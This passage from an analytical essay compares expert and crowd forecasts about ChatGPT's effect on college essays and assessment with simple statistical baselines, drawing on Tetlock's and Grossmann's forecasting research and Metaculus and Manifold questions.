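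Forecasters on Metaculus, a site where people state probabilities without betting, had an even easier question. In late July 2023, dschwarz (2023) asked whether any of Harvard, Stanford or MIT would drop essay requirements for that year's applications. The 47 forecasters put the probability at 1 per cent, and a month later the question resolved "no", which gives a Brier score of 0.0001. Earlier that year an admissions expert had predicted in Times Higher Education that more colleges would drop the essay or add measures such as supervised writing samples and unscripted interviews. The two forecasts are compatible, since smaller colleges could have made these changes even if those three did not. But two years later, when Kaplan (2025) surveyed more than 200 admissions officers, most of their institutions still had no official policy on AI in application essays.

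Real money might not have improved the forecasts on Manifold. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) describes a case in which both play-money and real-money markets gave an exciting claim far too high a probability because too few well-informed people bet against it. Exciting claims about ChatGPT were just as common. The number of traders also matters, and 17 is very few for a market.

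### Experts against simple rules

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes testing 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, over about two decades. He usually offered them three possible futures, for instance that a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same, and asked for the probability of each. He compared their answers with equal probabilities for all three and with simple rules, such as assuming each outcome would occur as often as it had in the past.

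On average, the experts did about as well as the equal split and worse than the better simple rules. Specialists barely outperformed well-informed people from other fields. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several, and those whom journalists quoted most tended to be less accurate. The last finding matters for December 2022 because most forecasts about ChatGPT reached the public through journalists, who had little reason to quote professors who expected little to change.

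Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023) tested social scientists on their own subjects in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. In spring 2020, 86 teams received past monthly figures on topics such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and forecast the next 12 months. Six months later, 120 teams made new or updated forecasts. The researchers compared the forecasts with those of three statistical models. If a measure stood at 10, 11 and 15 in the last three months, the historical mean would give a forecast of 12 for next month, a random walk would give 15 (the latest value), and a straight line fitted to the points would give 17.

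On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these models or the pooled guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the topic, included people from different disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. The pandemic began just before the tournament, so the teams were forecasting during a shock, as professors were in December 2022.

The random walk, which forecasts no change, would have been hard to beat on essays. Its forecast of essays' weight in Light's syllabi in autumn 2025 would have been off by about 1.4 percentage points, while a forecast that the weight would halve from its 2022 level would have been off by about 5.

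The same method fails where there is no past trend to extrapolate. In November 2022 the share of students who had used ChatGPT was zero, and a random-walk forecast would have kept it there. The data needed for a trend line did not exist until later, and even then the forecast would have been too low. A straight line through Pew's figures for American teenagers in 2023 and 2024 gives 39 per cent for 2025. The actual figure was 54 per cent, though part of the gap arose because Pew asked a broader question that year.

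So the research applies only partly to a new technology. Tetlock, like Grossmann and colleagues, mostly asked about things with a long record, such as growth rates and public attitudes. Grade weights and exam formats also have a long record, but chatbot use did not, so an expert who understood students could add something that no statistical model had. Goodman and Coles did this when they reasoned from the price of essay mills. Tetlock's later work suggests a way to combine historical data with expert judgment. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner describe how the best amateur forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for what is different about the case.

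### Where a simple forecast would have won

The simplest alternative to the experts' forecasts is therefore that little will change, which history and the random walk both support. By the end of 2025, it would have compared with the bolder experts' forecasts as follows.

| Case | "Little will change" against the bolder experts |
|---|---|
| Take-home essays disappear | Better on how much they count, worse on what they prove |
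| More cheating | Worse on the amount of work, better on the share who cheat in 2023 |
| Detection | No useful record to start from |
| Bans and acceptance | Worse on how soon bans ended, better on AI as normal teaching |
| Return to supervised exams | Better on size and speed |
| An AI tutor for every student | Better on uptake and results, worse on capability |
| Students stop thinking | Unsettled |

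The simple forecast beats the experts most clearly on exams, Khan's prediction about tutors, and the claim that teachers would stop setting essays. Even there, it would not have beaten every expert, because some made much the same forecast. Lametti and Krause expected the essay to survive, and Marche allowed ten years. Prediction markets can't be placed in the table because none of the Manifold questions about essays and AI text closely matches any of the seven cases, and their prices date from 2024 or later, when traders had already seen schools and students react to ChatGPT.

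This comparison relies on hindsight. Edison, Suppes and the online courses look like the obvious precedents now because classrooms turned out to change slowly. In December 2022 the most recent precedent was the pandemic, when American instructors changed their grading within a single semester. A forecaster who started from that example would have expected universities to rebuild their assessments by the following autumn, and would have been no more accurate than the people who announced the death of the essay.
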